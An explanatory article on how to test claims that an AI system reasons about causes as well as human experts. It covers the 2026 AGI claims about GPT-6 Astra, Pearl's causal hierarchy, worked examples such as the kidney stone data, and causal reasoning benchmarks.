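# Testing claims that an AI system reasons about causes as well as human experts

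## What the claim says and what a test must settle

Causal reasoning is reasoning about what causes what. Someone who asks whether a drug lowers the death rate, not just whether people who take it die less often, is asking a causal question. Developers and commentators sometimes announce that an AI system now handles causal or similar questions as well as people do, or that it matches human intelligence as a whole. A milestone claim is a public statement that an AI system has reached a named level of a named ability.

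Two prominent milestone claims date from September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra qualified as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as people across all intellectual work. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* as saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI did not declare Astra to be AGI on its launch page.

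On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The rest of his post, which appears in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, is about how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra and how many more were on the way. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents.

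The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. This is a more serious fault than being wrong, because if nobody has said what would count as AGI, no result from Astra could count against the claim.

The review also addressed confusion about which system had produced which results. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society therefore warned that capabilities demonstrated across several systems are not necessarily capabilities of Astra. The same applies to causal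 reasoning. If one model designs good experiments and another estimates effects well from hospital records, the developer has not yet shown that one system can do both.

### The terms of an evaluation

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action.

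A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The tasks may be fixed or freshly generated. One benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, places an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it tests how well the agent explores, builds a model that predicts what happens next, sets goals, and plans.

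The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a budget during a test. It can change a model's score greatly. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning state between requests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, for testing the whole system, including its tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and because people will use the system with its tools. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

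An expert baseline is the measured performance of qualified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Without one, a score doesn't show how the system compares with experts, since 80% may be strong if specialists average 60% but poor if they average 98%. For human baselines in general, Burnell and colleagues ask that people and the system get the same instructions, response format and access to external tools.

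### Why AGI has no agreed test

The AGI Society lists many proposed tests for AGI, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Others involve making coffee or holding down a job, and a recent one is a list of ten tasks drawn up by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another, and researchers disagree about which ones matter because they disagree about what AGI is.

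OpenAI alone has used two definitions of AGI. Its charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work; elsewhere the company has written of systems that are generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects to both in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. She says that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and labour markets. (A system could therefore cross the charter's threshold, or fall back below it, without changing.) She also asks which humans a "generally smarter" system is smarter than, at what, under what conditions and with what tools. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts that there will ever be a single test, because the G stands for "general".

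Psychologists have been measuring general intelligence in people for a century, but according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the debate over general intelligence in machines has mostly not drawn on their research. The paper also describes an older argument by François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, that a benchmark score measures skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. So two people who agree on a definition of AGI could still disagree about whether any benchmark score is evidence of it.

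Verdicts on Astra therefore differ. The research and consulting firm Forrester recounts in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Marcus replied to Huang within hours, saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester holds that AGI has arrived at a low level of competence, and accuses the sceptics of moving the goalposts. Johnson thinks there is no stable definition to judge by.

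### Four blanks

A claim about causal reasoning alone should be easier to define than a broader one. It is also a natural claim to make, because many researchers consider causal reasoning necessary for AGI. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has called its absence perhaps the biggest obstacle to human-level machines. Consider the phrase "AGI-level causal reasoning", which is modeled on the September statements rather than quoted from any developer. It leaves four things unspecified, and somebody must specify them before a test can begin.

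Anyone testing the claim must settle which ability "causal reasoning" refers to, because the term covers both knowing that a dropped glass breaks and working out from patient records what a drug does. Borrowing an existing definition of AGI does not settle this. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides intelligence into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It does not score causal reasoning separately. A question about what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete falls under general knowledge, while discovering the principles behind a phenomenon falls under on-the-spot reasoning. A system's total score therefore does not show its level of causal reasoning.

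A level of ability only has meaning relative to a group of people, and the two best-known definitions of AGI use different groups. Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it at least equals a "well-educated adult" in both the breadth and the depth of its cognitive skills. They score ten abilities out of 10 points each, and a total of 100 is AGI. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 in total, with 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing long-term memories, so a system can perform at "AGI level" in one ability without being AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave out specialised professional know-how. By their definition, a system could have "AGI-level causal reasoning" and still reason about causes no better than an educated person who has never analysed a clinical trial.

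The other definition comes from Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues defined levels of performance as percentiles of skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives them as the 50th percentile for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert" and the 99th for "Virtuoso", with "Superhuman" for systems that outperform everyone. The labels vary more than the numbers do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a later compendium, calls the 99th percentile "Exceptional". A developer who claims expert level would therefore do better to state the percentile.

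A percentile is meaningless without a named comparison group. Google DeepMind has used two such groups, one of which, in Burnell and colleagues, is a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these adults average 45 points on a 100-point causal test, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12, that trained practitioners average 72 with a standard deviation of 10, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. A system that scores 80 would be at about the 99.8th percentile of the adults but only about the 79th percentile of the practitioners.

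- Against the general sample it stands (80 − 45) / 12 ≈ 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, ahead of more than 99% of people.
- Against the practitioners it stands (80 − 72) / 10 = 0.8 above the mean, ahead of about 79%.

The same score puts the system past the line for "Virtuoso" in the first comparison but leaves it at "Competent" in the second, since the 90th percentile of practitioners is about 85 points. Other definitions cover a wider range of human standards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records one that refers to a typical human in most professions and another to the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

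A test must settle what range of tasks the claim covers. *Levels of AGI* has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* reports an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who see generality as a matter of degree and propose five levels. Their view fits causal reasoning better, because a system that handles drug trials and economic policy but not machine faults can't usefully be described as either narrow or general. A claim about such a system should list the tasks it covers.

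The **test conditions** include the harness, the time limit, the number of attempts and the money spent, for the people as well as the system. It also matters whether the system could have seen the tasks beforehand. Burnell and colleagues want private test items for this reason, and they want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

### Three readings

Different ways of filling the blanks turn the specimen into claims of very different strength.

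| Reading | The specimen rewritten | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark claim | On this causal benchmark, this system in this harness scores at least as high as these twenty epidemiologists did with the same tools and time. | A repeat under the same conditions in which the system scores clearly below the epidemiologists. |
| Domain claim | The system performs at expert level on each kind of causal task in this published list. | One kind of task on the list at which the experts are clearly better. |
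| General claim | The system would perform at expert level on new causal problems in any field, without special preparation. | A sound set of new problems, from any field, that experts in that field solve and the system does not. |

The benchmark claim is the easiest to check. It remains true even if the answers turn out to have been in the system's training data, because the system still got that score. But the developer could then infer nothing further from the score.

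*Levels of AGI* requires its percentiles across "most" tasks, so failure on a single task does not refute the domain claim. A critic has to show failure on at least half the tasks on the list. The list must also be public before the test, or the claimant can pad it with easy tasks afterwards.

The general claim is about problems that nobody has written yet, so no number of passes can prove it, but one solid failure counts heavily against it. Walsh told Information Age that he expected to find failures of this kind, in trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One wrong answer is not enough, because the output of these systems varies from run to run, sometimes wildly, as Burnell and colleagues warn. A critic therefore has to repeat the problem and show that the failure persists. The claimant has to commit to a harness before the test, because otherwise he can blame every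 failure on the harness and try another one.

If the general claim is true, the domain claim is true for any list of causal tasks, and the benchmark claim is true for any sound benchmark made up of such tasks. A system that does clearly worse than experts on a fair causal benchmark therefore does not have expert causal reasoning in general. But success on a benchmark does not establish the general claim. Johnson commented on Astra that a high score can establish strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself put a system in a different category of intelligence. A developer who has evidence for the claim in the first row of the table and announces the one in the third needs a further argument to connect them.

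## What causal reasoning consists of

A fair test needs an account of causal reasoning that is independent of the benchmark under discussion. The usual account is Judea Pearl's, which sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. Pearl sets out the levels in a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*.

### Three levels of question

An association is a statistical relationship between observed things. Customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and a shop can see this from its receipts. The relevant quantity is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred.

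An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. If a shop owner wants to know what will happen when she doubles a price, her old receipts don't give the answer, because customers may behave differently under the new price. Pearl writes the probability of y if someone makes x happen as P(y | do(x)).

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in a given case had something been different. A person whose headache went away after an aspirin may wonder whether it would have gone away without one. Courts ask the same kind of question when they decide whether an injury would have occurred without the defendant's action. The notation for the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred, is P(yₓ | x′, y′). No experiment can settle such a question directly, since nobody can go back and withhold the aspirin from the same person on the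 same occasion.

A structural causal model (SCM) covers all three levels. It has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its causes and from background factors, and a probability distribution for the background factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through an invented example. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance usually causes high blood pressure, and doctors usually give a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Each level of question calls for a different operation on the same equations:

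- For the association, run the equations as they stand. Among patients who take the drug 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't.
- For the intervention, delete the equation by which doctors choose and put a fixed value in its place. If everyone gets the drug, 25% survive. If nobody does, 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40% survive.
- For the counterfactual, take the patients who went untreated and died, keep their background factors, and rerun the equations with the drug. About 2% of them would have survived.

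The drug looks good in the raw figures because doctors give it mainly to resistant patients. This is confounding, in which a common cause (here, resistance) influences both the treatment and the outcome, and so produces an association that is not an effect of the treatment. The doctors nevertheless choose well, since about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with the drug. "Does the drug help?" therefore has several correct answers that seem to contradict one another, so test writers have to specify which question they mean.

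Not everyone accepts Pearl's scheme. *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a statistician's review of Pearl's popular book, expresses doubt that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct, and adds that causal arrows show whether an effect exists but not how large it is. Other critics have questioned whether counterfactuals are meaningful. Many statisticians prefer a different notation, but they still need assumptions. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines the field as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and notes that it requires assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. A test should therefore accept a sound answer in any of these vocabularies.

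### The kidney stones

Charig and colleagues compared treatments for kidney stones in 1986. Two of the treatments gave these results:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B with both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened here because three-quarters of A's patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, while three-quarters of B's had small ones.

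To compare the treatments on equal terms, an analyst asks how each would have done with the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 357 had small stones, or 51%. The adjustment weights the success rates by that mix:

P(success | do(A)) = P(success | A, small) × P(small) + P(success | A, large) × P(large)

- For A this gives 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 0.833.
- For B it gives 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 0.779.

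Treatment A now leads by 83% to 78%.

The adjusted figures are the effects of the treatments only under a causal assumption, which has two parts. The treatment must not have changed the stone size that the doctors recorded. And among patients with stones of the same size, nothing that influenced the choice of treatment may have influenced success except through the treatment itself. If surgeons had also avoided giving treatment A to frail patients, and frail patients do worse, the adjusted figures would make A look better than it is. Pearl's back-door criterion, the general version of this assumption, requires adjusting for variables that the treatment does not affect and that block every non-causal path between treatment and outcome. The table doesn't show whether the assumption holds, so an expert has to find out how the surgeons chose treatments.

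The same numbers would support the opposite conclusion if a trial had assigned the 700 patients to A or B at random, and "small" and "large" described the fragments left in the kidney a week after treatment. Treatment B would then leave small fragments, which pass more easily, in 270 of 350 patients, and treatment A in only 87 of 350. Because B works partly by producing small fragments, adjusting for fragment size would remove that part of its effect and make A look better, when the raw comparison correctly favours B. A system that has learned always to adjust will get this case wrong, and one that never adjusts will get the original case wrong.

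Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, a benchmark for AI agents that analyse data, ask directly which variables an analyst must not adjust for. In one of their invented scenes, a subsidy and the permeability of the subsoil determine whether farmers irrigate. Permeability also affects soil erosion, but nobody has measured it. No adjustment for the measured variables can then remove the confounding. (An analyst willing to assume more, for example that all the effects are linear, could still estimate the effect of irrigation by using the subsidy as a source of outside variation.)

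Identification is deciding whether a causal quantity can be computed from the available kind of data under the stated assumptions. Bareinboim (2025) describes it as a procedure that takes a query, a model that encodes the assumptions, and data, and returns whether the query is computable. It comes before estimation, and a larger sample does not help if the quantity cannot be identified. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives procedures that decide whether a quantity is identifiable for any causal diagram. Test writers can therefore use a computer to determine which questions have an answer.

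### Why data alone do not settle effects

The kidney stone table fits two causal stories, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. By their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost any SCM, knowing every true answer at one level is not enough to answer every question at the levels above it. "Almost any" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention.

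In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of all patients take a treatment, half recover, and recovery is equally common with and without treatment. Two models fit these records equally well. In the first, the treatment does nothing. In the second, each patient has or lacks two hidden traits, each independently with probability one half. Patients take the treatment if they have both traits or neither, and patients with trait 1 always recover. The treatment would also cure patients who have only trait 2, but they never take it. Giving everyone the treatment would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first model and raise it to 75% in the second. An analyst could not determine which model is true from any number of further records of the same kind.

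Experiments also leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half of the patients given a drug survive, as do half of those not given it. The trial would produce this result whether the drug did nothing to anybody or saved half of the patients and killed the other half. A patient who took the drug and died would have died without it in the first case, but would have lived in the second.

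Bareinboim and colleagues caution that the theorem doesn't prove causal inference from observation is impossible. With added assumptions, it often succeeds, as it does for the kidney stones. In general, though, answers about associations don't determine answers about interventions. So if a test question gives only correlations and asks for the size of an effect, the correct answer is usually that the evidence doesn't determine it. If the test writer expects a number, the question has to state the assumptions or cover a subject where the system can be expected to know them. A high score on questions about associations also doesn't show how well the system would do on questions about interventions, which require different information.

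### What an expert does

Calculation is a small part of causal reasoning. *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2010) presents a method for defining, estimating and testing causal claims. Leban and colleagues distinguish causal reasoning from data analysis, quantifying uncertainty, abstention and coding, and find that models good at one are not always good at the others. A fuller list of what an expert does has eight entries.

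| Skill | With the kidney stones | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | Ask which treatment would succeed more often if every patient received it. | Reporting whose patients did better. |
| Choose assumptions | Find out how surgeons chose, and judge whether anything besides stone size mattered. | Adjusting for whatever the table contains. |
| Decide identification | Conclude that, if only size mattered, the table is enough to compute the effect. | Computing an effect although an important common cause is unmeasured. |
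| Design a study | Assign future patients at random within each size group. | Collecting more records with the same bias. |
| Estimate | Obtain 83% for A and 78% for B. | Weighting each treatment by its own mix of patients. |
| State uncertainty | Give the difference as 5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 12. | Declaring A the winner. |
| Abstain | Decline to name the better treatment if nobody recorded stone size. | Falling back on the raw rates. |
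| Explain | Tell a surgeon why B looked better and what would change the conclusion. | Giving the right answer for a reason that doesn't support it. |

The interval in the table uses the standard normal approximation and treats the 51% share of small stones as fixed. It includes zero, so the 700 cases do not establish that A is better, even with the correct adjustment. A test that scored only the direction of the effect would reward a system for answering "A" with unjustified confidence.

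Abstention means declining to give a causal answer because the evidence does not determine one. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, argues that abstention has priority over reasoning about effects, because one must judge whether the evidence warrants a causal claim before working out the claim's direction. Okumura counts an answer as cautious if it acknowledges that the evidence is insufficient, names the specific obstacle (such as confounding or a missing control group) and proposes a way to check. This is a better standard than accepting "cannot tell" alone, which a system could give to every question. The models in Okumura's experiments usually met the standard when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but rarely when it called for practical advice.

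A developer who makes a domain claim should say which of the eight skills it covers. Estimating an effect from a causal diagram and a clean data table is one of them, but someone who hires an epidemiologist expects all eight.

### Whether right answers are enough

A system might give expert answers by remembering how textbooks treat familiar cases, and the kidney stone example is very familiar. Researchers disagree on what correct answers show about how a system reached them.

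*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models recite causal facts. In the paper's example, a scientist can discover that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many heights. An encyclopedia also states this fact, and a model trained on that text can answer a question about it without having seen any measurements, because it has learned which answers tend to go with which questions.

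Zečević and colleagues formalize this idea as the meta SCM, a causal model whose variables are facts about another causal model. Someone who only observes those facts, as a reader does, can answer questions about interventions in the other model. They use this to reconcile the success of language models with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the text already contains the causal assumptions that the theorem requires. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and reciting it was the best way to reduce its training error. They assume that the language model learns from text alone, with no measurements and no explicit causal assumptions.

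To prove the conjecture, a researcher would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the text, show that reciting them minimises the training error, and show that models do recite them. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps practically infeasible, so they tested models' answers to causal questions. GPT-3, from 2020, got 45% right on 20 questions about causal chains (if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?). Answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-3 got all of them right after seeing worked examples. GPT-4, from 2023, needed no examples, but Zečević and colleagues suspect that its training data included their questions, which were already public.

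One of their results counts against the conjecture. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things called quabs, blaongs and wahrgs, and no encyclopedia contains causal facts about these. The model may have learned the general rule that causes form chains, but applying a rule to unfamiliar objects is a modest kind of reasoning. Zečević and colleagues say that their evidence is not definitive, and that people, too, simply recall that it is colder at higher altitudes. Human experts get most of their causal knowledge from reading, so recall alone can't disqualify a machine. The assumption that the system has no measurements is also false for an agent that can load a table and analyse it, as the agents in *CausalDS* do.

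Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, try to prove a firmer limit, that common training methods cannot teach a model to distinguish causal graphs that generate nearly identical statistics. Their proof assumes that training barely changes the model's internal representations, which may not be true of large models in practice. They also mistakenly claim, in their main illustration, that the statistics contain enough information to tell a chain, A → B → C, from a fork, A ← B → C. The two graphs imply exactly the same independences, so no learner could tell them apart from those alone. An experiment could distinguish them, because changing A changes C in the chain but not in the fork.

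The parrot argument's remaining valid point is that a correct answer to a question the literature has already settled is weak evidence of reasoning. Test writers can respond by asking about new or invented systems, making the answer depend on data they supply, and including cases like the kidney fragments, where the textbook approach is wrong. They also need to balance the answers so that a system cannot do well by always saying "yes".

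Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study causal reasoning through decisions. They consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a choice that earns a reward. An intervention then changes one or more variables in the environment. The agent learns what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. They compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a treatment, and who must judge their risks without first experimenting on them.

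They prove that if the agent chooses optimally under every such change, then in almost all environments an observer can use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough for good decisions under these changes.

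A simplified case shows how choices can reveal probabilities. An agent decides whether to flag patients as high-risk. A flag earns 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not, while not flagging earns 0. If the probability of disease on a ward is q, flagging earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average. An observer then tells the agent that a patient comes from this ward with probability p, and otherwise from a group in which an intervention has eliminated the disease. Flagging now earns 3pq − 1 on average, so it is the better choice only when p is above 1/(3q). If the agent switches at p = 0.5, the observer can infer that q is 2/3. By repeating this while setting other variables to different values, the observer learns which of them affect the disease and how strongly.

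The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment and with all random mixtures of them. Its decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers flagging a patient but not treating one. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to decisions that do affect the environment, and that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the causal model. They leave out changes that add new variables or alter how cases enter the sample, both of which human analysts often face.

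Two further limits matter for a claim about expert reasoning. First, the agent "has learned" a causal model only in the sense that its choices contain the same information as one, so it may be unable to state its assumptions, recognise an unidentifiable effect or explain its answer. Second, the reconstructed model answers all questions about interventions but not, in general, those about counterfactuals, so even a perfectly adaptive agent might be unable to say whether the aspirin cured the headache.

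The theorem is compatible with the weaker form of the parrot argument, since a system can give a few correct answers from memory. But a system that makes good decisions under every possible change to an environment must contain at least as much information as a causal model of that environment. This is a reason to test a system on many announced changes to one unfamiliar environment, with no practice in between, rather than on the same number of unrelated questions. The tester should measure how far each decision falls short of the best one, because the size of the shortfall limits what the tester can infer about the system's causal knowledge.

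No test will cover every change. If a tester can leave each of ten yes/no variables alone, flip it, or fix it at yes or no, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, without counting mixtures of them. The tester therefore has to sample, and should choose the changes at random so that the developer cannot prepare for them. Some tasks should also run over several steps. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), which presents a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over time, an agent that pursues only immediate results can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

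## Benchmarks that ask causal questions

Most causal benchmarks are sets of written questions. They differ mainly in how much of the problem the test writer has already solved. Some questions give the causal graph and every probability, so the system only has to calculate the answer. Others describe a policy, and the system must work out how to measure its effect.

Early optimism about language models came from results on easier questions. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and co-authors reported that the models were highly accurate at identifying which of two named variables causes the other, and at answering counterfactual questions. According to *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the models inferred causal relationships from the variables' names alone and outperformed traditional statistical methods. The parrot argument applies directly to such results, since a model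 may need only a variable's name to recall a settled fact.

Test writers have since tried to stop models from relying on familiar wording. CausalProbe-2024 uses news articles published after the models' training data ended, and *CausalFlip* (2026) is designed so that a model relying on similar wording will answer wrongly. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced the nouns in existing questions with placeholders such as X₁. This lowered the scores of nine large models by about 30 points on average on CRASS, a set of 274 multiple-choice counterfactual questions. The drop is only limited evidence that the models relied on familiar wording, because replacing the nouns also removes facts needed to answer everyday questions, such as whether a dropped object is fragile and what it landed on.

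### Everyday cause and effect

*INTUIT* (Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues) tests causal common sense with short stories. In one story, somebody either puts a glass ornament down gently or drops it, and the reader chooses among four accounts of what happens next. The two versions are otherwise almost identical, so a difference in accuracy between them comes from the causal inference. Filler text makes some versions easier ("the glass ornament was very fragile") and others more distracting. Longer versions also vary the ornament's value, and the reader must work out whether it breaks and whether anyone is upset.

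Domain experts wrote 24 story templates without using language models. A program called VIGNET then filled in names, places and objects to produce 5,760 questions. Each template includes its answer key.

Prunty and colleagues recruited 147 adults online. On stories with one inference, people scored about 86% in the baseline condition. GPT-4o was about 3 points behind them overall, and three smaller OpenAI models were roughly 9 to 12 points behind at baseline. On the longer stories, people's scores fell to about 70%, and to about 52% when they had to make both inferences. GPT-4o did about as well. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

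INTUIT also asks separately about the knowledge a story requires, such as which objects are fragile, a check that other test writers could copy. GPT-4o got only 59% of these questions right, although it nearly matched people on the simpler stories. Prunty and colleagues see reason to doubt that a test measures the intended ability when a system does well on the main task but poorly on its prerequisites. The researchers didn't give these questions to the human participants because they assumed adults would find them too easy.

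INTUIT's questions involve everyday events, such as dropped ornaments, that require no expertise. The benchmark can therefore support a comparison with ordinary adults, but not a claim about expert causal reasoning. Persistent failure on it would still count against the general claim that an AI system reasons about causes as well as human experts, since experts such as epidemiologists also have common sense.

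### Problems with the probabilities supplied

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known formal test. *Causals* (2026) reports that it has 10,112 questions across Pearl's three levels. One CLadder story concerns smoking, tar deposits and lung cancer. A question of this type, with invented numbers, might read: "Smoking affects cancer only through tar, and no common cause links any of the three. Tar is present in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. Cancer develops in 50% of people with tar and 10% of those without. Does smoking raise the chance of cancer?"

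- If everyone smoked, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42% would develop cancer.
- If nobody smoked, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18% would.

The answer is yes. The answer key comes from a formal causal calculation rather than human judgment, so it is easy to produce and usually reliable. But the question covers only two of the eight expert skills, identification and estimation. As Okumura points out, CLadder supplies the graph and the numbers, so it never tests whether the evidence justifies any causal answer.

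The smoking question also fails to detect a solver who confuses observing with intervening. Nothing confounds smoking and cancer in it, so that solver still gets 42% and 18%. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this defect in 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions they generated, before filtering them. They also report that some CLadder questions have missing conditions or ambiguous wording. A tester should count such questions before treating a CLadder score as evidence about interventions.

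GPT-4 originally scored 62% on CLadder, where guessing scores about 50%. In 2026 Yu and Zhou tested five small open models on 1,500 of the questions. The models averaged 51% on associations, 62% on interventions and 56% on counterfactuals. When placeholders replaced the variable names, the intervention score fell to 54%. Nine larger models, including versions of Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, lost 6.7 points on average with placeholders. The questions can be solved without the names, so the loss is fair evidence that the models had relied on familiar associations, such as the one between smoking and cancer.

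Renaming could hardly have lowered the association score, because 51% on yes/no questions is close to guessing. The lack of a drop is therefore weak evidence for Yu and Zhou's conclusion that renaming had not simply made every question harder. Their main comparison also scored the first word of each answer, before the model could do any working, and few statisticians could do the smoking calculation without working. Prompts with worked examples or step-by-step instructions did not restore the lost accuracy in the models they tried, but the study does not show how GPT-6 Astra would do with time to calculate.

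*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) applies a similar test to newer closed models. It supplies a complete causal model as program code, with up to ten variables, and asks for the value of every variable after an intervention or in a counterfactual case. GPT-5.5 answered 45% correctly when the variables had nonsense names and 61% when they had medical ones. The medical programs were not renamed copies of the nonsense ones, so they may have been easier. After training on similar nonsense problems, a small model rose from 15% to 39% on that type, but only from 18% to 31% on the medical problems. Practice on one format can thus bring a small model close to a much larger one on that format, with less improvement elsewhere.

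Dai and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 100 questions of each of 18 types. It answered 58% of the questions on average treatment effects correctly, but 36% of those on whether an effect is identifiable. If the identifiability questions are yes/no with balanced answers, 36% is worse than guessing, and the model may have misread the format or conventions. A tester would need to read the wrong answers before concluding that the model cannot judge whether an effect is identifiable.

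### From correlations to causes

Corr2Cause, also from 2023, contains more than 200,000 synthetic puzzles. Each puzzle lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the solver decides whether a causal conclusion follows. For example, given that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, the solver must decide whether A causes C.

If A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, both must cause C, provided there are no unlisted common causes and no effects that exactly cancel out. If C caused A instead, A and B would be correlated, either because C also caused B or because B influenced A through C. The same reasoning rules out C causing B. A program can check this by listing every causal graph that fits the stated facts, so the answer key does not depend on opinion.

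Roy and Parbhoo report that GPT-4 scored 29.1 on Corr2Cause without worked examples, while a comparison method from 2023 scored 92.0. These are macro-F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections for each of six causal relations and then average the results; 100 is perfect. Neither score establishes how a current system compares with an expert, because GPT-4 is more than three years old and the comparison method's result shows that a method can learn these puzzles, not that it matches expert reasoning.

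The puzzles also omit much of an expert's work. Real data never come with a list of exact independences. An analyst has to infer them from a finite sample and decide whether it is plausible that no important variable is missing.

### Statistical traps

CausalPitfalls, a benchmark by Du and colleagues, gives a system data and tests whether it avoids well-known errors. It has 15 challenges, including Simpson's paradox, selection bias and applying a result to a different population. Each challenge has five datasets of more than 500 cases and five versions of the question, with progressively fewer hints. The table shows the versions for Simpson's paradox and the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the ten models, averaged over all 15 challenges.

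| Level | What the question supplies | o4-mini, no code | o4-mini, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | Names the confounder, says how to adjust for it, and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present | 61% | 57% |
| Easy | Names the confounder as a possible influence and mentions the paradox | 54% | 50% |
| Medium | Mentions "relevant confounders" and asks for uncertainty | 48% | 49% |
| Hard | Mentions only "potential confounders" | 31% | 34% |
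| Very hard | Asks whether the treatment affects the outcome | 18% | 33% |

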